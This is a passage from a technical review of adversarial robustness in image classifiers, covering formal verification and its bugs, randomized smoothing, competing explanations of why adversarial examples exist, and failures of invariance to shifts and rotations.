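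With k undecided units there are up to 2^k combinations, which is about a billion for 30 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Good bounds often settle large groups of combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that shows why. These problems translate logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore also solve these formulas quickly, and computer scientists know of no method that does.

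The number of undecided units doesn't alone determine how much computation verification takes. Troxell and colleagues found that, when the margin depended on only a few inputs, a higher share of undecided units hardly affected how often verifiers ran out of time.

Researchers can make networks easier to verify by training them for tight bounds as well as correct answers. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

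| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
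| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the wide network in the second row, robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the images on which the verifier timed out are robust. The range for the standard network at 8/255 is much narrower, from 35.49% to 36.83%.

These guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The leading network on RobustBench is far more accurate on such images at the same radius of 8/255, although its robust accuracy is measured with attacks and not proved.

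### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals, so it also works for networks too large for exact methods. It builds a new classifier from the original one. To classify an image x, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

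Suppose the original network classifies a share p of all possible noisy copies of x as "3", with p above one half. Changing x by r centres the noise on a new point, so this share may fall, and the proof must bound how far it can fall.

The set of points that the network labels "3" has probability p under the original noise, but it could have any shape. The worst shape is the one that loses the most probability when the noise moves by r. Moving the noise makes a point less likely the further the point lies in the direction opposite to r. The worst set therefore consists of the points furthest in that direction, which form a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to r. For this half-space to have probability p, its boundary must be at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. After the move, the boundary is closer to the centre of the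 noise by ‖r‖, so the probability of "3" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖/σ)

No other set with the same starting probability can do worse. The share stays above one half, and "3" keeps its majority, whenever

‖r‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the guaranteed L2 radius is about 1.16.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for flat boundaries. The smoothing guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape, but it covers only the classifier that takes the vote. The original network may still misclassify an image right next to x.

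Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate is statistical. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "3", p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it classifies all of 100,000 copies as "3", the radius is only about 1.91. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder for the original network to classify.

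If every pixel value in a 32 by 32 colour image may change, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees that the network's answer stays the same only for changes of up to about 5/255 per value, which is less than the usual benchmark allows.

### How proofs go wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim of robustness is much harder, and an error in the verifier's code or arithmetic can produce a false claim.

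Rounding is one source of error, because most proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on different machines, and a score very close to zero can change sign. Troxell and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard on exploiting such errors in verified networks.

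VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers since 2020, used to accept counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a network robust while another submitted a counterexample, and both could count as correct. From 2026, the altered input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers still allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needs this allowance can't overturn another tool's proof.

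According to Troxell and colleagues, the competition used majority voting when tools disagreed because of numerical tolerance, and treated a network as robust if no tool produced a valid counterexample. The 2025 rules, as described by Kaulen and colleagues, put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. A false proof was therefore penalized only if another tool found the counterexample.

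Testing verifiers on problems with hidden counterexamples can expose false proofs of robustness. Zhou and colleagues ran several verifiers on 206 such problems, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Every answer of "robust" was wrong, because each problem had a counterexample.

| Verifier | False proofs | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by unit | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by input | 7 | 206 |
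| NeuralSAT, dividing by unit | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by input | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in a library that both tools used to calculate bounds for average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their averages. The library treated all patches as if they lay side by side without overlaps or gaps, so it returned wrong bounds when they didn't. A majority vote among tools offers little protection against such a bug, because these two would have given the same wrong answer. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

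The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, though its developers suspect the way it works with an outside solver. PyRAT reached no verdict on any of these problems, so its lack of false proofs is little evidence that it is sound on them.

Troxell and colleagues tested whether verifiers wrongly report robust networks as non-robust, and the reverse. They built 225 problems in which the network is provably robust and ran five verifiers on them. Several returned "not robust" on some of the problems, often because of numerical tolerance. Some of these mistakes came at a perturbation radius of 0.999 times the distance to the nearest error. A mixed-integer solver computes that distance and also rounds, so these labels are less certain than those that follow from algebra alone. In a separate test with radii larger than the distance to the nearest error, a popular verifier wrongly returned "robust"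 because of a bug in how it handled errors that could involve any one of several wrong classes. Its developers have fixed the bug.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one answer marked incorrect. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 marked incorrect. The counts of incorrect answers include answers of "not robust" without the required counterexample, so they aren't counts of false proofs. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output their proofs of robustness in a form that other programs can check.

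### Valid counterexamples that people would not count as errors

A verifier can also correctly check a property that is too strict. The usual property requires the network's answer to stay the same throughout the ball, even if a changed image could reasonably belong to another class. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this matters in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). In one of their examples, α,β-CROWN altered a "0" so that the network classified it as a "6". The altered digit looks like a 6, so a person might accept either answer.

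One study ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. It used other networks instead of a human expert to judge the counterexamples, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A counterexample counted as a false positive if about 30% of these networks gave the altered image the same label as the network under test. In total, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The paper reports 6.9% and 1.95%, but those figures match only one network from each dataset, at a radius of 0.03.

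Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye and judged 79 of the 695 from MNIST (11.4%, though the paper gives 12.86%) and 35 of the 615 from CIFAR-10 (5.7%) to be false positives. The substitute experts had missed some false positives and wrongly flagged a smaller number of genuine counterexamples, so automatic checks of this kind may undercount false positives.

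They also changed the property to let the network give any label that the substitute experts had accepted for the original image. For the same MNIST network, the share of false positives among the new counterexamples fell to 3.2%. α,β-CROWN could certify only slightly more images, 307 instead of 294, so most of the network's failures were genuine errors under either definition.

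## Explanations of why counterexamples are so common

Most of the counterexamples that attacks and verifiers find in ordinary networks are genuine errors, and nearly every image has one nearby. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: networks respond too linearly, they rely on patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can disrupt, the inputs that networks confidently assign to a class spread through too many dimensions, or networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Concentration of measure and the law of robustness limit how robust a classifier can be, but they don't show which patterns fool a particular network or why those patterns often fool other networks too.

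### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear. People build them from parts such as ReLU units because nearly linear functions are easier to train, and images have a great many pixels. If a linear score has n weights whose average absolute size is m, an FGSM step of size ε changes the score by

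ε·m·n

With ε = 0.1, m = 0.05 and n = 784, this is 3.92, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005.

If this is the cause, simple linear classifiers should fail too, and averaging several networks should help little because they all respond similarly. Both predictions held on MNIST. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to 99.9%. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of images altered to fool one member.

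Strongly nonlinear models should resist adversarial inputs better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence is high only near learned central points. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions proved hard to train.

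High dimension and linearity don't fully explain why counterexamples are so common. Copying every pixel of an image doubles the attack's effect on a linear score, but it also doubles the effect of the image itself. A linear classifier is easy to fool only if its weights respond to patterns that vary little among real images. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin proposed that decision boundaries tilt towards the data along such directions.

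### The path to an adversarial image

Each linear piece of a ReLU network covers a region of input space where the same units are active. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every region that a straight line crosses. The method follows the line through the first layer and splits it wherever a unit switches on or off, then does the same to each resulting segment in the next layer.

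They applied the method to the line between an image and its FGSM version, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The line crossed many regions, and in one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many per unit of length as a line in a random direction. They concluded that this falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

Counting regions is a weak test, because a line could cross a thousand regions whose slopes are almost identical. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and found an average error of more than 250%. This is good evidence that the network isn't close to linear over the length of an attack.

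A large error is weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up. If the slope of the loss along the path rose from 1 to 3.5, the error would be 250%, but the FGSM step would still increase the loss, and by more than the linear estimate. FGSM succeeds often enough that the initial gradient must usually be a useful guide. But the gradient must also change enough to matter, because PGD, which recalculates it at every step, usually increases the loss more.

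The claim that networks are too linear is harder to reconcile with the finding that networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones. A path of the same length crossed up to five times fewer regions in the attack-resistant networks. A nearly linear function is robust if its slope is gentle, so steepness matters more than linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument explains how small changes add up once the slopes are steep, but not why training makes them steep in directions that people ignore.

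### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some patterns in images predict the label, even on new images, but can be reversed by a small change to the image. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks learn these too.

A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change to each image that the perturbation set allows. The fragile features are useful but not robustly useful.

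A simplified version of an example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how such a feature can arise. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each of 3,072 pixels equals 0.05·y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel barely predicts the label, but the sign of the pixels' average matches it 99.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, cuts the accuracy to 0.3%. The classifier uses a real correlation in the data, but it is also linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation applies too.

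If real networks work this way, the changes that fool them should carry information about the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and slightly altered the image until the network chose that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so that a picture that people still saw as a dog might be labelled "cat".
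4. They trained a new network on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. To a person, nearly all the labels in the second row look random, and those in the third row look consistently wrong. The third row is the harder test. Its labels follow a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list, so a network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary dogs as the class after dogs and score near zero.

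The results also linked fragile features to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained several architectures on images altered to fool one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

### The published replies

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the work in 2019, with a response from Ilyas and colleagues. Goh asked whether the altered images also contained traces of robust features from the target class. Using the relabelled images, he trained a linear classifier on the internal features of an adversarially trained network. It scored about 23% when the target classes were random, and about 7%, below chance, when they followed the fixed rule. Such traces could therefore account for part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, but they don't explain the 43.7% with the fixed rule.

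Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed to fool one network without transferring to others. A new network trained on them with the wrong labels learned essentially nothing about ordinary images. He also described a task without fragile predictive features on which trained networks still had adversarial examples. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a single network, as Ilyas and colleagues accepted. Their experiment shows that adversarial examples found by standard attacks contain predictive patterns, but not that all adversarial examples must.

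Wallace showed that the images don't need to be altered. He trained a new network only on ordinary images that another network had misclassified, labeled with that network's wrong answers, and the new network still classified many test images correctly. Training on one network's errors can therefore transfer much of what it learned to another, and this may have happened in the original experiment too. What the new network learned there must still have been predictive, because it worked on ordinary images, but its high accuracy doesn't measure how much of the old network's vulnerability comes from fragile features.

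### Inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues start from the network's regions, not from patterns in the data. For each class c, they consider every input to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class. One hypothesis is that this manifold spreads through so much of the input space that it comes close to every image, including images of other classes.

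To sample from the set, they generate an image of uniform random noise and use gradient ascent to raise the probability of class c. After each step they reset any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1, and they stop once the probability passes 0.9. They measure how widely up to a million such samples spread by using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, the ratio is

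(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are the same, and 1 if all the variation lies along a single axis. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give a ratio of about 2.02, because the third axis adds little variation.

| Images | Participation ratio | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3,072 |
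| Confident inputs of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Confident inputs of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Natural images of one ImageNet class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Confident inputs of a standard ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

The pattern also appears in CLIP, which wasn't trained on a fixed list of classes. The ratio was more than 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters. The sampled images looked like noise in both cases.

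Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios. The average squared distance from a random image to the set also increased as the ratio fell, from close to zero at the highest ratios to about 600 at the lowest.

In the most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios looked like real animals, although each had started as noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from sets with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This suggests that the ratio is related to something relevant to human vision.

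### From correlation to cause

The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and it can be high even for a set with almost no volume. A set with one point at each end of every axis, for example, has the maximum ratio and zero volume. Because a network's scores are continuous, every input it classifies confidently is surrounded by a small ball of others that it also classifies confidently. The set of such inputs therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense, whether or not the network is robust. A ratio of 250 means that most of the variation lies along relatively few axes.

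The starting noise also affects the measured ratio. A million images of uniform noise would have a ratio of about 3,063 before any gradient ascent, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. The ascent has to move these images only a short way, so they keep nearly all of their original spread. The measurement is good evidence that a confident input lies close to almost any noise image, but it largely repeats what the distance measurement shows, so it adds little independent support for the hypothesis.

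The threshold of 0.9 could exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give their chosen class a probability of 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A robust network's samples therefore probably have to move further from the noise to reach 0.9, which tends to lower the ratio.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal step with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid placed at random in the input space. As the ellipsoid's dimension grows from very low to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, but the usual CIFAR-10 attack, which changes each value by at most 8/255, can move an image by at most 1.74. In this model, extra dimensions can bring the set closer, but not close enough for adversarial examples.

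No experiment has lowered the ratio directly and then measured robustness. When adversarial training lowers the ratio, the drop may be a result of robustness rather than its cause. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while its confident inputs remain very widely spread, though the highest levels of robustness may still require lower ratios.

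The comparison with people is also uneven. Natural images are only a sample of what people can recognise, since a noisy cat or a line drawing of a cat is still a cat. If natural images had a ratio of 10, adding independent noise as variable as the images would raise it to about 40, still far below 3,060, so leaving out noisy images is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But researchers can't use gradient ascent to sample the full set of images people recognise.

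### Features that share directions

The fourth explanation is superposition. Researchers often treat a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 500 units can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but superposition lets it represent many more features by using directions that overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once, because inactive features can't interfere with the others.

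Suppose a network must report which of four inputs is largest, but has to pass them through two hidden units. It can represent inputs 1 and 3 as opposite directions along one axis, and inputs 2 and 4 as opposite directions along the other. Its four scores are then

x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁, x₄ − x₂

For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the first score is 0.6 and the second is 0.5, so the network correctly chooses class 1. If the input changes to (0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0), the first input is still the largest, but the first score falls to 0.52 while the second rises to 0.54, so the network chooses class 2. Raising the third input helped cause this error, though it has nothing to do with whether the first input is larger than the second. With four hidden units, the network could give each input its own direction, and only a change that made the second input the largest would change the answer to class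 2.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. The researchers hesitated to extend the result to real networks because there were already other good explanations of adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated and extended this experiment. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was active. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. The amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability, since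 adversarially trained networks were often more robust than it alone would suggest, and vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the numbers of classes and hidden units in small linear networks that had to choose the class with the most total evidence. When there were as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without adding hidden units. When they forced one class to keep its own direction, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

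The form of an attack can also be predicted from the network's internal directions. The best L2 change moves each input in proportion to the dot product of two vectors, the input's internal direction and the difference between the target and source class directions. PGD found nearly the same changes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in these networks.

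### Evidence from image networks

The evidence for image networks is less direct, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and narrowed the layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared the changes in the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes expected from interference in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

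These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how easy the networks are to attack. Attacks still succeeded on the network with ten units, which had room to give each of the ten classes its own direction. Interference between class directions in the final layer therefore isn't necessary for adversarial examples, although interference in earlier layers could contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient.

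Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in an image network directly, so they compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may have fewer features to represent if they don't use fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues' account implies. The autoencoders would then reconstruct their activations better even if the remaining features shared directions as much as before.

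Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' features. At the last stage of the network, the average number of active features was 126 for an ordinary image, 128 for an FGSM image and 351 for a PGD image. Interference could explain the increase under PGD, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also respond to unfamiliar activations with more features.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed a network's internal geometry without adversarial training by training it one layer at a time and controlling the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. Its accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and random noise than an ordinarily trained network's did. But its hidden units used tanh, which can cause gradient masking, so the result needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks.

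### What would separate the explanations

Several of the explanations can be true of the same network. In the 3,072-pixel example, fragile features and linear addition describe the same failure. Superposition could determine which irrelevant features push a score towards the wrong class, and widely spread confident inputs could result from any of the other three causes. The explanations conflict only when supporters claim that one is the main or only cause.

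Comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks can't show which explanation is right, because adversarial training changes too many things at once. In adversarially trained networks, paths through input space cross fewer linear regions, the inputs classified with confidence are less widely spread, and autoencoders reconstruct the activations more accurately. A useful test must change one suspected cause and hold the others as constant as possible.

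| Explanation | When adversarial examples should transfer | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear addition | When both networks resemble the same linear classifier | Make the response less linear but equally steep |
| Fragile features | When both networks use the same fragile patterns | Remove those patterns from the training images |
| Excess dimension | No specific prediction | Reduce the spread of confident inputs without training on attacks |
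| Superposition | When both networks arrange their features alike | Give each feature its own direction |

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their prediction about transfer on MNIST. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. This agreement fits the linear explanation, but it also fits the fragile-features explanation, since two classifiers that learned the same patterns from the data could make the same mistakes.

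Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove fragile patterns from the training images. They used an adversarially trained network to build versions of the images that kept only the features it relied on. A new network trained on these versions in the ordinary way was more robust than one trained on the originals, which supports their view that networks are vulnerable because they rely on fragile patterns. However, a robust network shaped the new images, so the images may have passed on its behaviour in other ways.

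Stevinson and colleagues varied how often inputs of different classes were active together, without changing the rule for the correct answer. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. Transfer thus depended strongly on whether the networks arranged their features alike, although the correlations also changed the data.

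When inputs are independent, the evidence for a third class gives no information about which of two other classes has more evidence. If changing the evidence for the third class helps switch the network's answer between the other two, the error comes from how the network uses its space, not from a predictive pattern in the data. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on these small networks would help distinguish the two explanations, provided that the attack could change only the inputs of uninvolved classes. If superposition alone caused the errors, a new network trained on the relabelled inputs should learn little about the correct answers. Neither study includes this experiment.

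## Invariance, and who decides the correct answer

The explanations in the last section concern small pixel changes that people ignore. People also ignore some changes that are large in pixels, such as moving a whole photograph slightly to one side. A classifier f is invariant under a set of transformations if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every input x and every transformation T in the set. Invariance is only desirable where the correct answer is invariant too. Moving a "6" by one pixel leaves it a "6", but turning it upside down makes it a "9".

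### One-pixel shifts

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a map of responses, and when an object moves, its responses move with it. Many networks then average each map into one number, which doesn't depend on where the responses are. This design seems to guarantee invariance to shifts, and training on randomly placed crops of each image should reinforce it.

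Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this with six networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. They moved each image by one pixel rather than searching for harmful changes. With crops like those used in training, the shift changed the top answer of five of the networks for 5% to 14% of images. When they shrank the images and placed them on a black background, the shift changed the answer for 11% to 29%.

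The cause is subsampling. To save computation, most convolutional networks repeatedly discard positions from their response maps, for instance by keeping every second one. Suppose a filter responds only where a shape is exactly centred, so that one row of its map is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh positions, the kept values sum to 0. If the image moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the kept values sum to 1. One of the tested networks keeps only one position in 60 along each axis after all its subsampling, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

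The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Blurring the two rows with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then keeping every second position gives 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the total no longer depends on the shift. But if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies max(0, z), the totals become 0 and 1, so they depend on the shift again. (The paper prints 6 in place of 1, which doesn't affect the argument.) Networks with added blurring still changed their answer for about 15% of the shrunken images. A small CIFAR-10 network without subsampling was fully invariant and about as accurate as one with it, but omitting subsampling takes too much computation for large images.

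Training doesn't fill the gap, because networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in images that resemble their training images. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of a centred face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test images very similar to the training images, but it changed the answer almost 30% of the time for the least similar ones.

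Newer models do better. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would. A random shift of this kind changed DINOv2's label for 2.4% of images, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it for 6.6%. They also used each model's internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For about 40% of images, the paper's headline figure, some one-pixel shift changed which picture came first. That matters to people who build other systems on these representations, but the figure overstates how often the model misidentifies what an image shows, because two pictures of the same class may be almost equally similar to the original.

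They also proposed a simple repair, choosing the crop by a fixed rule that depends only on the crop's pixels, so that a photograph and its shifted version usually yield the same crop. This reduced DINOv2's label changes under the worst one-pixel shift to 1.3%, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

Better designs can also supply most of the missing invariance. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer whose predictions stayed the same under 99.2% of random whole-pixel shifts, compared with 83.7% for the original design, with practically the same accuracy. These shifts were cyclic, so pixels that left one edge reappeared at the opposite one. When a real camera moves, new content comes into view instead, but the remaining failures may still be few. Shifman and Weiss tested a convolutional network with guaranteed invariance to cyclic shifts, and the worst realistic one-pixel shift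 changed its predicted label for 2.7% of images.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed larger changes and looked for the worst one. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. Each change has three parameters, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image.

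| Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Gradient search | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses caused more errors than 200 gradient steps, although gradient steps work better than random guesses for pixel changes. The loss rises and falls many times as an image rotates, so a gradient search gets stuck on a low peak.

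The transformed digits must still be recognisable, because a network trained on randomly rotated and shifted digits classified 95.8% of them correctly even in the worst of the 775 positions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 6.6% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame, so loss of content at the edges isn't the main cause of the drop.

Robustness in a norm ball gave little protection. An MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks had 1.2% accuracy in the worst position, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and voting over several transformed copies of each input raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

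### When the answer should have changed

All of these are sensitivity failures. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studies the reverse failure, in which the correct answer changes but the network's output does not.

Any ImageNet classifier has to discard information, since it reduces about 150,000 numbers to 1,000 scores. Jacobsen and colleagues built a fully reversible network to find out what is discarded. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as some ordinary networks of the time, and a gradient search produced nearly the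 same effect in an ordinary one.

These changes have no size limit, which makes them hard to tell apart from plain misclassification. A picture that looks like a dog and has a cat's scores is an invariance failure if we start from the cat, and a sensitivity failure if we start from the dog. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore added a limit. Starting from a correctly classified input x, they count x* as an invariance failure if

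f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

where O is the labelling oracle. The oracle must also recognise x* as a member of some class, so scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it doesn't count.

A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust and fails whenever the correct answer changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give a less extreme example, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are close to one of these values, so the classifier resists fairly large L-infinity changes. But rounding also erases strokes drawn in grey just below 0.5, which people can see, so a "4" made by adding such strokes to a "1" can become identical to the original "1".

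The same paper returns to Gilmer and colleagues' two concentric spheres. Its classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 dimensions. The measured distance is never longer than the true distance, so the classifier never mistakes a point on the inner sphere for one on the outer sphere. A search for sensitivity failures on the inner sphere therefore finds none, and someone who ran only that test would conclude that the classifier was perfect there. But a point that moves outwards along the omitted dimensions reaches the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

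### Why no single radius prevents both failures

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem is how researchers measure distance. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned, because moving a "3" by one pixel changes some pixel values by nearly 1, while faint strokes can turn some digits into others without changing any pixel by more than 0.3.

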